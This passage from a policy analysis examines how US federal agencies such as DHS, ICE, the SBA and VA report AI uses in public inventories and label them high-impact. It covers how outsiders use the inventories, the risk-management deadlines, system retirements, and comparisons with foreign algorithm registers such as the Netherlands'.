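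Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, calls this defense a fallacy. OMB instructs agencies to judge the output and its risks whether or not a person oversees the decision, which partly supports her view. But the words "principal basis" leave room for the department's argument, because if an officer has checked an address against the original warrant, the warrant is arguably the principal basis for the decision.

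The argument is weaker for tools that choose which cases people look at. Social Security uses one model to find disability claims that are very likely to succeed, so that staff can approve them quickly, and others to flag decisions that probably contain errors. Staff still decide every claim, but the models affect who gets an early answer and who gets extra scrutiny, and careful review of individual files doesn't undo that. Das and colleagues found that agencies had labeled almost half of these tools high-impact.

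In August 2026, OPM, which wanted agencies to use more AI, explained how it thinks the definition applies to federal hiring. Its chief information officer, Adam Starr, thought "overly cautious" agencies were treating every hiring tool as high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026).

OPM says four kinds of use are generally not high-impact: drafting job announcements and related material, supporting the evaluation of applicants, checking a file for missing paperwork before a job offer, and analyzing past hiring in aggregate. The second is the controversial one because it includes screening résumés. OPM accepts that OMB presumes this use to be high-impact, but argues that the presumption does not apply if an authorized official reviews the applicant's full documentation, decides on that basis, and would have reached the same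 result without the AI. It applies similar reasoning to tools that score or rank candidates, if an official can trace each score to the agency's scoring plan and the applicant's own answers.

OPM states that claiming to have a human reviewer isn't enough, and that a use is high-impact if officials in practice approve the AI's output without independently reviewing the record. Many of the published justifications would fail this test. The sentence that Justice used 32 times, for example, contains no facts about how anyone reviews the AI's output.

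Under the test, AI saves the official little time. An official who reads every applicant's full file and could defend each decision without the summary has done most of the work the tool was supposed to reduce. With hundreds of applicants, officials will be under pressure to trust the ranking and read only the files near the top. OPM's own rule would then make the tool high-impact, but the agency would have to notice and change the label.

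Anex-Ries, who wrote CDT's reviews, told FedScoop that the guidance is generally a positive step because it gives agencies clear instructions. The concern is that a tool can summarize job candidates and recommend some of them, which obviously influences who gets hired, without being subject to the required safeguards.

The public will see little of the evidence either way. OPM's model wording for the determination leaves a space for the specific facts of the agency's workflow, and OPM tells agencies to revisit the decision if testing shows that the review isn't working. But the determination goes to the agency's chief AI officer. The inventory includes only the reason, and only if the agency accepts that OMB's presumption covers the use.

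Homeland Security's résumé screening tool was in the top category in the 2025 file, and the department promised to identify potential impacts later. If the department decides that its reviewers meet OPM's conditions, it can change the label and will no longer have to report whether it did the assessment.

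## Finding out who uses the inventories

NBC News reported that an error in an AI résumé tool sent new ICE recruits to field offices without training. When the Department of Homeland Security later published its 2025 inventory on January 28, 2026, FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) pointed out an entry for a tool that uses OpenAI's GPT-4 to review and score résumés. ICE wrote in the entry that it began using the tool that month. The reporter couldn't tell from the entry whether this was the tool in the NBC story.

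An assessor has to look for documents that rely on the inventory, such as news stories, lawsuits, congressional letters and audits, because download counts would not show what readers did with a file. The assessor should also check whether the author got the information from the inventory and whether the agency answered. The disclosure rules that worked gave some reader a decision to make and gave the publisher a reason to care about it. Few readers of the federal inventories have a decision to make that the agency has reason to care about.

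### Reporters

The January list was the first from Homeland Security to name the data company Palantir, although people had long assumed the department was a customer. One of three new Palantir entries for ICE, *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing*, covers a tool that sorts tips from the public. According to the entry, a commercial language model writes a short English summary of each tip and recommends a case category from a fixed list, so that staff can reach urgent tips sooner.

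ICE had been using the tool since May 2, 2025, nearly nine months before it appeared on the public list. The tool handles personal information, but ICE labeled it "not high-impact". ICE doesn't have to explain that label in writing, so readers can't see why it thinks that choosing which tips look urgent doesn't significantly affect people. Wired also covered the tool and, as Tech Policy Press notes, found a contract that appears to describe it.

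About two weeks before the inventory came out, 404 Media's *ELITE the Palantir App ICE Uses to Find Neighborhoods to Raid* described ELITE, the Palantir tool that officers use to find people's addresses. The article drew on internal ICE material, procurement records and an ICE official's sworn testimony, and most of what the public knows about how ELITE works comes from it. Officers see a map of possible targets, each address has a confidence score, and some of the addresses come from the federal health department. The inventory added Homeland Security's reason for not labeling ELITE high-impact. 404 Media was also the first to report on Mobile Fortify, ICE's face-matching app.

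Other outlets used the file as data. Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) counted 86 law enforcement uses among the department's 238. Tech Policy Press built a searchable tracker that lets readers compare the new list with the previous one, because the department's own search tool was out of date.

Tech Policy Press also reported that the risk-management fields seemed to be more than 80% empty. But those fields were required for at most 55 of the 238 entries, so even a properly completed inventory would leave them blank in at least about 77% of entries.

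When FedScoop asked NASA in April why so few of its 425 entries were high-impact, its spokeswoman said that most of the agency's AI was still in research, and that NASA had first identified three uses as possibly high-impact but decided after an assessment that they didn't qualify. Bovens's definition of accountability requires this kind of explanation, but NASA gave it voluntarily. Homeland Security did not respond to FedScoop's request for comment in January, and FedScoop had no way to make it explain.

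### Advocacy groups and litigators

Just Futures Law, an immigrants' rights legal organization, and the Latino advocacy group Mijente began studying Homeland Security's AI in early 2024. They then published a report, *Automating Deportation*, met with the department, and organized letters demanding that it shut systems down, according to *Five Findings from an Analysis of the US Department of Homeland Security's AI Inventory* (Shah, 2025).

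Shah, who directs Just Futures Law, writes that pressure from civil rights groups led the department to end some programs, answer the groups' questions, and publish pages naming tools it had never identified before. By the end of 2024, the department had shut down two programs the report covered. One was Asylum Text Analytics, which looked for signs of fraud in asylum applications, and the other predicted whether staff would approve a particular immigration form.

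This is the strongest documented result any outside group has obtained, but the evidence for it comes from the head of an organization that applied the pressure. In late 2024, the department was also trying to meet OMB's new requirements for tools that affect people's rights, and it asked for more time on several other tools. It may have dropped the two programs partly to avoid that work.

It is also unclear how much the inventory helped. The groups mostly complained about what the public list left out, and they had to find the missing tools themselves. When the department published a fuller list in December 2024, Shah found it hard to use. Some contract numbers were missing and others matched no contract. The department had marked some uses as "retired" because they had ended, and others only because it had decided they weren't AI.

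An entry can still be a good starting point for a records request, because someone who knows a system's name can ask for its contract or impact assessment. The Freedom of Information Act also gives the requester the right to ask a court to order the agency to answer, which the inventory rules don't. The lawsuit that revealed ICE's internal list of AI tools depended on that right, as does Just Futures Law's current suit over ImmigrationOS.

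Courts can also question officials directly. In an Oregon case in December 2025, almost two months before ELITE appeared in the inventory, an ICE officer testified that the app works "kind of like Google Maps" and that it "could say 100 percent, and it's wrong". The inventory entry has nothing as informative about how reliable the addresses are.

### Members of Congress

That testimony appears in a letter that 33 members of Congress sent to the heads of Homeland Security and ICE on April 14 (Office of Rep. Goldman, 2026). The letter asks about Palantir and other surveillance technology. Its ten footnotes cite newspapers, 404 Media, the court testimony, three congressional hearings and an inspector general's report, but none cites the AI inventory, which had been public for 11 weeks.

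The members first asked the department to identify every database, analytics program and application it uses in immigration enforcement, and to state whether a contractor built or maintains each one. The inventory already contained part of this information for the systems that count as AI. The members also asked for information that inventory entries don't contain, such as the value of each Palantir contract and the number of officials who may use ELITE.

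The inventory could have improved some of the questions. The members asked whether the department had assessed its Palantir systems but did not ask about the label that excused it from reporting an assessment of ELITE. They could have asked how the department reconciles its written reason for the label with its officer's testimony about how the app guides enforcement.

Congress has more power over agencies than any other reader because it sets their budgets. But all 33 signers were Democrats, who were then the minority in both houses, so they could ask for answers by April 24 but couldn't issue a subpoena.

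### Researchers

In an April 2026 analysis for Brookings, Valerie Wirtschafter used the inventories to study how quickly the government is adopting AI and what is slowing adoption. She matched more than 1,000 uses between the 2024 and 2025 files by agency and name. Of those that agencies had labeled in 2024 as affecting rights or safety, 175 (85%) kept a high-impact label and 32 lost it. Nine of the 32 were Justice Department law enforcement tools, including some that help FBI field offices sort threats.

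Das and colleagues later matched more uses with a more elaborate method and got almost the same share, 84%. The two independent teams could check each other's work only because OMB publishes a single file with the same columns for every agency.

Brookings also found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some required information about safeguards. Das and colleagues found the question about potential impacts blank in 45% of entries. The Brookings figure is much higher, but it covers all the safeguards and counts those still in progress as missing, because the systems were already running.

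Her notes help explain the inconsistent labels. When an AI output wasn't the "principal basis" for a decision, ICE marked the use as presumed high-impact but determined not to be. Customs and Border Protection, in the same department, labeled such uses high-impact but noted that the output wasn't the sole basis for action. Only some agencies listed statistical programming languages such as R as AI uses. The files don't include AI deployed through the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting effort.

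Brookings recommends a consistent ID number for each use, fuller answers about safeguards, and a written overview from each agency of how its AI use has changed. Researchers can compare agencies better than other readers can, but an agency loses little from a think tank's criticism unless someone with authority takes it up. Some agencies did respond to Lawrence and colleagues' 2022 count of missing inventories.

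### Agencies and OMB

One original aim was for agencies to learn from each other's inventories, but there is little evidence that they do. Martorana reported in January 2025 that agencies had built over 35% of their operating AI on existing data platforms or with code or data reused from another use case. This suggests that agencies share tools internally, but it doesn't show that anyone found a tool through the inventory.

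Outsiders have used the inventories to look for duplication. *AI in the Federal Government*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, examined the Justice Department's 240 entries for 2024 and concluded that they covered only about 100 to 110 distinct uses. The department had 12 license plate reader systems and nine systems for transcribing audio and video. The FBI, the Drug Enforcement Administration, the firearms bureau and the department's inspector general each used a different plate reader.

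Separate systems may sometimes make sense, for example if bureaus have different security needs. But anyone at the department with the same spreadsheet could have spotted the overlap and asked about it. Justice's list grew to more than 300 entries in 2025. Better reporting may explain some of that growth, but the growth doesn't suggest that the department has been merging its systems.

OMB has used the data to promote adoption. FedScoop reports that Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, told a conference in April 2026 that over three quarters of the largest agencies had given a major AI chatbot to at least 10,000 employees. Ueland welcomed this as proof that the government could adopt new technology quickly. An agency that hopes to please OMB therefore has a reason to list many uses, but less reason to describe their risks.

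### The Small Business Administration

Auditors check the inventories and also use them as evidence. For a July 2025 report on generative AI, GAO chose 12 agencies that had publicly reported using it and reviewed the inventories of 11 of them. This method can easily miss an agency that publishes no inventory.

The Small Business Administration (SBA), which backs loans to small companies and helps them win federal contracts, was one such agency until 2026. GAO examined the SBA because two House Democrats, Nydia Velázquez and Hillary Scholten, had asked for a study of AI in small-business contracting and research programs. GAO's *AI in Small Business Contracting* (2026) also covered whether the SBA had reported its own AI.

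| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2021 | The SBA adopts machine learning to prevent fraud in pandemic loans, but publishes no inventory |
| 2024 | It compiles an internal list of 21 uses and promises to publish an inventory by December, but doesn't |
| March 2025 | It pauses all AI use while it reviews its policies |
| January 2026 | It signs a $300,000 fraud-detection deal with Palantir and misses the inventory deadline |
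| March 12, 2026 | It publishes its first inventory, with seven uses |
| May 4, 2026 | GAO reports, and the SBA agrees with its one recommendation |
| June 23, 2026 | The House passes a bill requiring yearly reports on the SBA's AI |
| July 2026 | The SBA expands its work with Palantir |
| September 28, 2026 | The SBA's inspector general publishes an advisory on its AI |

Officials told GAO they had believed the agency had nothing to report from 2021 to 2023. They had not looked for AI outside the chief information officer's office, so they missed the fraud tool. They couldn't explain why the agency had not published its 2024 list. Nobody had documented the decisions, and the staff responsible had left.

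GAO's audit ran from September 2024 to May 2026, so the SBA published its first inventory while auditors were asking about it. Their questions probably helped, but Brookings counts nine agencies that first reported uses in 2025, so the SBA might have published anyway. The new list also covered little that the public would encounter, since officials told GAO that all seven uses were at an early stage and had no end users yet.

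GAO recommended that the SBA specify who is responsible for the inventory and keep records of key decisions. FedScoop's *House lawmakers seek more AI transparency from the SBA* reported that the House Small Business Committee unanimously approved H.R. 8881 later in May. The full House passed the bill in June without a recorded vote, and it went to the Senate.

According to the Congressional Record (2026), the bill would require a yearly report to the House and Senate small business committees on the SBA's AI uses, their benefits and risks, and how people can stay involved in important decisions. The agency would have to brief the committees within 30 days of each report.

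This arrangement is better than the inventory in one way. Like the mine-safety filings, the report would go straight to readers who can act on it, and the briefing would let them question the agency. But the bill doesn't require the SBA to make the report public. A separate bill, H.R. 8664 (U.S. Congress, 2026), would order the SBA to carry out GAO's recommendation and give the committees a plan within 45 days.

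The inspector general then found a problem that the first inventory didn't reveal. *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026) reports that the advisory focused on an unlisted pilot to detect fraud in pandemic loans, and links the pilot to the Palantir deal. The pilot may have been left out because of timing, since the SBA signed that deal in January 2026 and its inventory was for 2025.

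Whether the pilot is high-impact is a more serious issue. The inspector general believed that it met OMB's definition, but SBA managers disagreed, even though the model could flag loans as fraudulent. If the managers are right, OMB's required safeguards don't apply to the pilot.

The SBA accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations. Four concern its governance board, its AI strategy, and its policies on data and generative AI. The other two call for a process to collect every AI use at least once a year and a better process for identifying high-impact ones. The inspector general will close the recommendations when the agency provides evidence that it has carried them out.

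Official readers therefore got the SBA to publish a list and promise better procedures. This was easier than most oversight of AI because anyone could see that the agency had missed its legal deadline, and because GAO and the inspector general could demand records and interviews. The dispute over the Palantir pilot is harder to settle because it depends on judgment. By accepting the recommendations, the SBA agreed to improve how it labels its systems, but not to change the pilot's label.

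### People whose cases an AI system handles

The borrowers have the most at stake. Smith (2026), in *SBA Widens Palantir Deployment to Hunt Pandemic Loan Fraud*, reports that by July the SBA had suspended over 150,000 borrowers linked to $10 billion in suspected fraud. That total covers the whole crackdown, and Palantir's software may have flagged few of these borrowers. A suspended borrower who read the SBA's inventory would not find the pilot. Even if the SBA added it, the borrower would learn only that the agency uses such software, not whether it flagged their loan.

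The entry for ICE's since-retired Hurricane Score, which estimated how likely people under supervision were to break the rules, had the same problem. Someone in the supervision program could have read it and guessed that ICE had scored them. But Shah notes that, according to the entry, the department would not tell the person or their lawyer their score. They couldn't find out whether the score was wrong or whether an officer had relied on it.

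Other laws require individual notice. A US lender that rejects someone because of their credit score must tell them so and disclose the score, and New York City's hiring law requires employers to tell applicants about the software used to assess them. A notice arrives when the person has a decision to make, such as whether to appeal. A public list is more useful for finding patterns, since one rejected borrower's letter can't show that a model makes the same mistake in thousands of cases or that nobody tested it. A lawyer with several clients' notices and a detailed inventory entry could look for repeated mistakes and a lack of testing.

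Notice doesn't help much if there is nowhere to object. Martorana reported that just under half of the uses affecting people's rights in 2024 had a way to contest the result or opt out. The letter to Homeland Security describes US citizens in Minnesota who reported that immigration agents told them they were being recorded with facial recognition. These people had notice, but ICE acknowledged in its January entry for Mobile Fortify that it had not set up an appeal process. According to Tech Policy Press, 404 Media documented a case in which the app misidentified the same woman twice during one raid.

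## Checking whether agencies changed or dropped systems

The duty to fix or stop an AI system comes from OMB's minimum risk-management practices, not from the inventory. Those practices apply to high-impact systems, for which agencies must also answer the most inventory questions. When an inventory lists a new safeguard or a dropped system, an outsider has to check whether the agency made the change, and then whether publication, OMB's binding practices or something else caused it.

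### The 2024 deadline

Under M-24-10, agencies had until December 1, 2024, to put safeguards in place for AI that affected people's rights or safety, or stop using it until they did. OMB allowed extensions of up to a year for uses that could not feasibly comply by then. To request one, an agency had to apply before October 15, explain why it could not comply in time, describe its interim protections, and give a plan for meeting the full requirements.

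According to *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference* (2024), a federal web page published that December, 206 of the 227 uses that agencies had then listed as affecting rights or safety received extensions. Agencies most often needed more time for practices such as independent evaluations and impact assessments, so many of the government's highest-stakes systems were running without basic checks. When reviewing the requests, OMB considered whether a refusal would force the AI offline and interrupt critical government work.

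The agencies at least took the rule seriously enough to ask for extensions. Homeland Security also dropped two immigration tools that autumn, possibly to avoid the work of complying. The extensions would have run out by December 2025, but OMB never had to enforce that limit because M-25-21 replaced the old memorandum in April 2025 and gave agencies another 365 days. A system with an extension could therefore run without the full safeguards until April 2026, 16 months after the original deadline.

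### The April 2026 deadline

By April 3, 2026, agencies had to document seven practices for each high-impact use: testing before deployment, an impact assessment, monitoring, operator training, human oversight, a way to appeal where appropriate, and a way to give feedback. If a use didn't comply, the agency had to "safely discontinue" it.

The required impact assessments are useful to anyone checking later. Each must include comments from a reviewer inside the agency who did not help develop the system, and the signature of the official who accepts the risk. An agency that completed its assessments should be able to produce one for every system.

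Unlike its predecessor, the 2025 memorandum allows no extensions, but it allows two exemptions. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice after concluding in writing that it would increase overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer must make this decision personally, report it to OMB within 30 days, and recertify it every year. The agency must publish a summary with its reasons, as far as the law allows.

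Pilots are exempt from the practices if they meet four conditions:

- The pilot is limited in scale and duration.
- The chief AI officer has certified it, and the agency tracks the certification centrally.
- People who may interact with the AI can opt in or out, when possible, with enough notice to decide.
- The agency applies the minimum practices where practicable.

The memorandum sets no penalty for missing the deadline, and a footnote says that it creates no rights for the public. OMB can ask an agency for its documentation, but someone harmed by a noncompliant system can't use the memorandum to make the agency switch it off.

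### What agencies did

For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies in April what they had done. Several gave answers that readers could compare with the agencies' updated inventories.

| Agency | What officials told FedScoop | What the updated inventory contained |
|---|---|---|
| Labor | The department had paused or discontinued every use that fell short | One high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information |
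| NASA | The agency had removed uses that fell short, and its one high-impact use had proper guardrails | Monitoring for that use still in progress, and no completed independent review |
| State | The department had not decommissioned any use | One high-impact pilot retired, and no information about appeals for the other two high-impact uses |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Staff were still confirming the status of existing uses | A records system moved from high-impact to not high-impact, and one deployed high-impact use not yet compliant |
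| Energy | No response | Two Microsoft Copilot uses at Oak Ridge National Laboratory moved from high-impact to not high-impact |
| General Services Administration | The agency had not had to end any use | No risk levels |

The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice and Homeland Security had neither posted an update nor replied. Homeland Security had been in a partial shutdown for more than 50 days, though agencies had known about the deadline for a year.

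NASA's statement is ambiguous because the agency could have removed a use from service or only from the list. The Labor Department may have stopped some risky systems, but its previous inventory gave no risk levels, so an outsider can't tell which ones. The State Department's two accounts may be compatible if officials don't count ending a pilot as decommissioning a system.

The original labels at Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency may have been too cautious, because an office assistant that drafts emails isn't normally a principal basis for a decision about anyone. But in both cases, changing the labels also removed a requirement to comply.

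FedScoop found only one waiver in use. It lets Los Alamos National Laboratory skip independent review of a tool that searches documents for lessons learned. The Energy Department had labeled the tool not high-impact, so it didn't need a waiver. An agency can avoid all seven practices by changing a system's label to not high-impact, which takes much less work than a waiver, so the lack of waivers elsewhere is poor evidence that agencies complied.

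### Veterans Affairs

VA had far more high-impact systems to deal with than these agencies. In OMB's combined 2025 file, Das and colleagues found 94 deployed high-impact VA entries with no answer about potential impacts. FedScoop reported that VA posted a new version after the deadline, with all nine governance questions answered for 90 deployed uses. VA had moved four others back to pre-deployment or retired them, which exempted them. Together these make 94, so VA probably reviewed all the entries Das and colleagues found.

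This is real progress in reporting, but there are several possible explanations for it. VA may have tested these systems long before and not filled in the form. Its staff may have rushed the assessments before the deadline, or written answers without doing much new work. A department official had already told Nextgov/FCW (*VA’s latest AI inventory includes new suicide, EHR-focused use cases*, 2026) that the inventory showed "stronger governance", when the answers were still missing. The signed assessments would help show which explanation is right. If most of them predate the inventory, VA had a reporting problem. If officials signed dozens in the same week, an auditor should read a sample closely.

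It is also unclear why VA moved the other four. According to *VA Lists Suicide Prevention, EHR Applications in AI Inventory* (Smith, 2026), VA had already retired dozens of AI projects before February. Four more changes could be ordinary turnover, unless VA made the earlier retirements to prepare for the deadline. For a use that went from deployed to pre-deployment, the simplest check is whether clinicians can still open it.

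The deadline also had no effect on systems that VA didn't consider high-impact. VA staff widely use two general chatbots, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, and may use them with patients' information. VA's inspector general (VA OIG) identified a patient safety risk in how VA used generative AI, and its later review suggests that VA had not classed these tools as high-impact. So VA could answer every required question about its 90 listed systems without addressing this risk.

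### Homeland Security's July update

Homeland Security posted its update in July 2026, more than three months late. It had generally filled in the safeguard answers for its high-impact uses. But FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) compared the new list with the January version and found many other changes:

| System | Change between January and July | Reason in the entry |
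|---|---|---|
| Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity (Customs and Border Protection) | High-impact to presumed high-impact but determined not; safeguard answers erased | None |
| Consular Consolidated Database (Citizenship and Immigration Services) | High-impact to presumed high-impact but determined not | The system works as an advanced search of visa data and is not a principal basis for decisions |
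| Answer Engine (Transportation Security Administration) | Raised to high-impact; in use since June 11 | None, but the entry describes safeguards |
| License Plate Capture and Analysis (ICE) | Deployed to pilot; safeguard answers erased | None |
| Real-Time Language Translation Services (ICE) | Pre-deployment to deployed | Not applicable, but the entry gives a start date of June 2025 |
| AskTSA (Transportation Security Administration) | Entry deleted | None |

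The traveler identity entry breaks OMB's rules, which require a public reason for that label. Tom Bowman of CDT called it possibly the most troubling entry, because Customs and Border Protection had described its safeguards and then removed the description. The agency may still have the safeguards in place.

Homeland Security reported that the license plate tool became operational in September 2025, and every safeguard answer in the January entry was "in-progress". By April 3, ICE had to finish the safeguards, obtain waivers, or stop using the tool. In July the tool was a pilot, which might not need the safeguards or waivers.

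If ICE really returned the tool to a pilot, the tool should have fewer users or locations, an end date, and a certificate from the chief AI officer. Contract changes might also show fewer licenses. If nothing changed except the word "pilot", the tool doesn't qualify for the exemption. Drivers can't easily opt out of a license plate reader, but the memorandum requires an opt-out only "when possible", so the lack of an easy one wouldn't disqualify the tool.

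An entry's start date is one of the few ways to tell, without internal records, that its listed stage is wrong. The translation tool, which ICE used in immigration interviews, had been operating for about seven months when the January inventory listed it as pre-deployment. The same inventory listed a Coast Guard system for spotting people in distress in the water as a pilot, although it had been operational since September 2024. An assessor should compare each entry's stage with its start date, and then compare both with contract dates, privacy documents and official testimony.

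The same question applies to the Small Business Administration's fraud-detection pilot, which its inspector general considered high-impact. Federal contract documents call it a "Pilot and Bootcamp", but the agency has since expanded its work with Palantir, and Bracken reports that the agency had not convened its AI governance board. If the inspector general is right that the pilot is high-impact, the agency would need to show that the pilot is still limited and that its chief AI officer certified it.

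### The Hurricane Score and the other retirements

Homeland Security also retired four systems between January and July: the Coast Guard tool, a programming assistant at Customs and Border Protection, ICE's résumé screener, and the Hurricane Score. The first three were short-lived or minor compared with the Hurricane Score, which ICE had used since February 2019.

The score, which helped ICE decide how closely to supervise people with open immigration cases, ran from one to five, with higher numbers for people the model rated as more likely to abscond. Mackler explains that the model took a person's existing level of supervision into account. Someone under stricter supervision was therefore more likely to get a high score, which could justify even stricter supervision, so a mistake could reinforce itself unless an officer stepped in.

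Retiring such a model could substantially help the people it scored, but it doesn't undo earlier decisions. If ICE doesn't review the supervision levels that officers set using the score, some people could remain under stricter conditions because of their old scores.

There are several plausible reasons why ICE retired the score:

- **The rule.** ICE may have been unable or unwilling to complete the required assessment and testing. The timing fits, although a noncompliant system should have stopped in April, and FedScoop doesn't give the date of the last score.
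- **Poor performance.** Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings guessed that it hadn't helped officers as intended.
- **Outside pressure.** Advocacy groups had campaigned against Homeland Security's AI and sued for records about it.
- **A replacement.** ICE has been adopting other tools, including ImmigrationOS, and one of them could now do a similar job.

Publication alone is a weak explanation because the score stayed in use for about 19 months after the December 2024 inventory described its possible errors. Publication may still have helped critics build their case. Dated test results, the contract's end date, and instructions to officers would help distinguish these explanations. Officers' current screens would show whether they still see a risk rating under another name.

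The résumé screener lasted only about six months. ICE may have dropped it because of the rule, because of criticism of its hiring, or because it had finished screening most of its new recruits. As FedScoop notes, hiring tools that fit OPM's August guidance would not have to follow the minimum practices, so ICE could later adopt a similar screener with fewer safeguards.

A reported shutdown can be hard to confirm. Shah wrote that Homeland Security had ended Asylum Text Analytics by the end of 2024, but in August 2026 Mackler described the tool in the present tense, as flagging asylum applications for extra scrutiny. One account may be out of date, or staff may have kept part of the system. A record of when the tool last processed an application would resolve this.

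Three of the four retired systems were high-impact, although only 55 of the 238 uses in the January inventory had that label. If the department had picked four uses to retire at random, at least three would have been high-impact only about 4% of the time. This is some evidence that high-impact systems face extra pressure, but it doesn't show whether the pressure comes from the rule they must meet or from the lawsuits and press coverage they also attract. The evidence is weaker if AskTSA counts as a fifth retirement and wasn't high-impact, because the chance of at least three high-impact retirements then rises to about 8%.

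### When there are too few people to review the output

Agencies often justify a lower-risk label, or an answer about safeguards, by saying that a person checks the AI's output. That check can stop, for example if the agency loses staff, while the software and its inventory entry stay the same.

Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager at the Agriculture Department, told a conference in October 2026 that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because the government no longer had the resources. He wanted AI agents to do the work and report back, with minimal privileges and continuous monitoring (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). He works in IT security, so his remarks are not evidence that caseworkers have stopped reviewing decisions about the public. A Customs and Border Protection official at the same event supported keeping humans in the loop.

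Suppose ten officers each spend 12 minutes checking a recommendation. If the agency cuts five of them and the caseload stays the same, the rest have six minutes for each. The inventory could accurately state, both before and after the cut, that an officer reviews every case.

Some AI systems examine too much material for people to review most of it. Mackler describes ICE's plans to hire nearly 30 contractors to look for deportation leads on social media, and says the agency bought access to software that can analyze over 8 billion posts a day. The contractors could check the posts the software selects, but not much of what it passes over.

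An assessor should ask how many cases each reviewer handles, how long they spend on each, and how often they reject the AI's recommendation. A very low rejection rate might mean that the AI is accurate or that reviewers are approving everything. An auditor could tell which by having experienced staff decide a random sample of cases again without seeing the AI's output.

### Separating the effect of publication from the effect of the rule

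Publication clearly made these changes easier to notice. FedScoop found the missing safeguard answers by comparing the January and July lists. There is much less evidence that publication caused any agency to stop using a system. Agencies must both have safeguards for high-impact uses and publish them, so a simple before-and-after comparison can't separate the effects of the two requirements.

The mine-safety study avoided this problem. Federal inspectors enforced the same safety rules at mines with and without the new financial disclosures, so the researchers could estimate what the extra publicity added. A similar comparison is possible for AI. The Defense Department publishes no inventory, but OMB exempts only the intelligence agencies and national security systems from the minimum practices. The department's other high-impact uses should therefore have safeguards even though they don't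 have to be listed publicly.

Military and VA hospitals, for example, may use some of the same commercial diagnostic products. GAO could compare how often each department tested, restricted or dropped the same product before and after VA published its safeguards. The departments differ in other ways, so earlier data on how often each made such changes would strengthen the comparison.

GAO could also study high-impact uses that civilian agencies report to OMB but withhold from the public. These uses must meet the rule too, but many probably involve law enforcement, so GAO would have to compare them with similar uses that agencies disclose, preferably in the same bureau.

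Outside researchers could run an experiment without access to internal records. They could list entries with a missing reason or an unfinished safeguard, choose half at random, and write to the agencies about those. Any later difference between the halves would show the effect of acting on a published entry. Since both halves would be public, the experiment wouldn't measure the effect of publication itself. OMB could measure that by publishing the safeguard answers for a randomly chosen half of the uses a few months before the rest.

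The biggest practical problem is that agencies rarely retire systems. Suppose 5% of high-impact systems would retire anyway during the study, and letters would raise this to 15%. Researchers would need roughly 140 systems in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, but the 2025 file has only 227 deployed high-impact uses. They would do better to measure more common responses, such as completed tests, new appeal procedures or corrected labels, and ask for documents showing that each one happened.

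## What public algorithm registers in other countries have shown

All US civilian agencies follow the same OMB rules, so the American inventories can't show how well a differently designed register would work. Other governments have made different choices about who must register, what they must describe and who checks the entries. A 2024 report, which Das and colleagues cite in their study of the American inventories, counted 69 active public algorithm repositories worldwide. But the *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) found that only 18% of countries require disclosure of government AI, the lowest score of any policy it measured.

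### What the forms include

The broadest evidence is the September 2026 comparison by Das and Guha. They searched for each country's name with terms such as "AI register" and kept national or international lists that named individual systems, leaving out lists from single cities or agencies. They found 17 national sources, but Australia, China and India had not released usable data. The other 14 sources and two international collections gave them 8,368 records covering 72 countries.

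To compare the forms, they matched each form's questions to a shared list of 23 concepts. For example, "human involvement" covered both whether a person must review an output and whether a person takes part in the final decision. They then recorded which concepts each form included and how often organizations gave an answer.

| Concept | Forms that include it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Name of the system, responsible organization | 16 |
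| Type of technology | 15 |
| Description, stage of development | 14 |
| Risks | 2 (Netherlands, US) |
| Legal basis | 2 (France, Netherlands) |
| Outside evaluation | 2 (France, US) |
| Way to appeal | 1 (US) |

The lower rows probably undercount a little, because the detailed part of the British template has sections on risks and appeals that the researchers may have missed if they worked from the shorter summary data. Most registers would still give no starting point to anyone who wanted to challenge a decision.

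The US form covered 21 of the 23 concepts, more than any other, but American agencies answered only 54.9% of its questions on average. Argentina's form covered five concepts and was always complete. A government can have a higher completion rate because it asks for less, so an assessor should consider the rate only alongside the list of questions.

The comparison is a poor measure of how much AI each country uses. The US and the Netherlands supplied 61% of the records, and some systems appear in more than one source.

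### The Netherlands

Amsterdam opened its register in September 2020. Cath and Jansen criticized it in *Dutch Comfort* (2021), a response to the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who had praised the registers in Amsterdam and Helsinki for making AI an ordinary public utility. Floridi argued that officials behave better when somebody may be watching. US water systems improved before their first public reports, which gives that idea some support, but those utilities also had legal limits to meet.

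Registration in Amsterdam was voluntary, and the register had three entries, for checking parking, sorting complaints about public space, and detecting illegal holiday rentals. Cath and Jansen considered these largely uncontroversial. The rental system is a partial exception, since it estimates how likely a person is to be breaking the rules. But Cath and Jansen were right that the register contained nothing on welfare or policing, where Dutch algorithms had done the most harm. It left out the police's facial recognition trials, which took place where the city was testing its own cameras.

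In 2021, the city removed two entries from the register's homepage without explanation. One described a camera system that monitored social distancing. Readers couldn't tell whether the city had stopped using the system or had only stopped listing it.

The Dutch government created its national Algorithm Register in response to a scandal in which the tax office used algorithms to identify suspected childcare-benefit fraud and wrongly accused thousands of people. The scandal brought down the government in 2021, and the register opened in December 2022. It covers algorithms in general, including simple ones, so an agency can't leave out a system by arguing that it isn't AI.

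*Algorithm Registers* (Nieuwenhuizen, 2025) draws on interviews with 27 people who produce or might use the Dutch registers, and on 33 policy documents. The intended readers were well represented. At an earlier stage, reported in *AI Registers for Public Organizations* (Nieuwenhuizen and van Vliet, 2023), 14 of 20 interviews were with oversight authorities or watchdog groups. These readers did not find the registers useful, and public organizations disclosed information selectively.

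Nieuwenhuizen still called registration a "meaningful box-ticking exercise" because it may discipline the organizations that do it. For example, a governance specialist at the Dutch competition regulator, which had registered 15 algorithms, told the government website NL Digital Government that registering had forced staff to decide what counted as an algorithm and had given them a clearer view of what they used. She was describing her own program, and taking stock of algorithms is a smaller change than fixing or dropping one.

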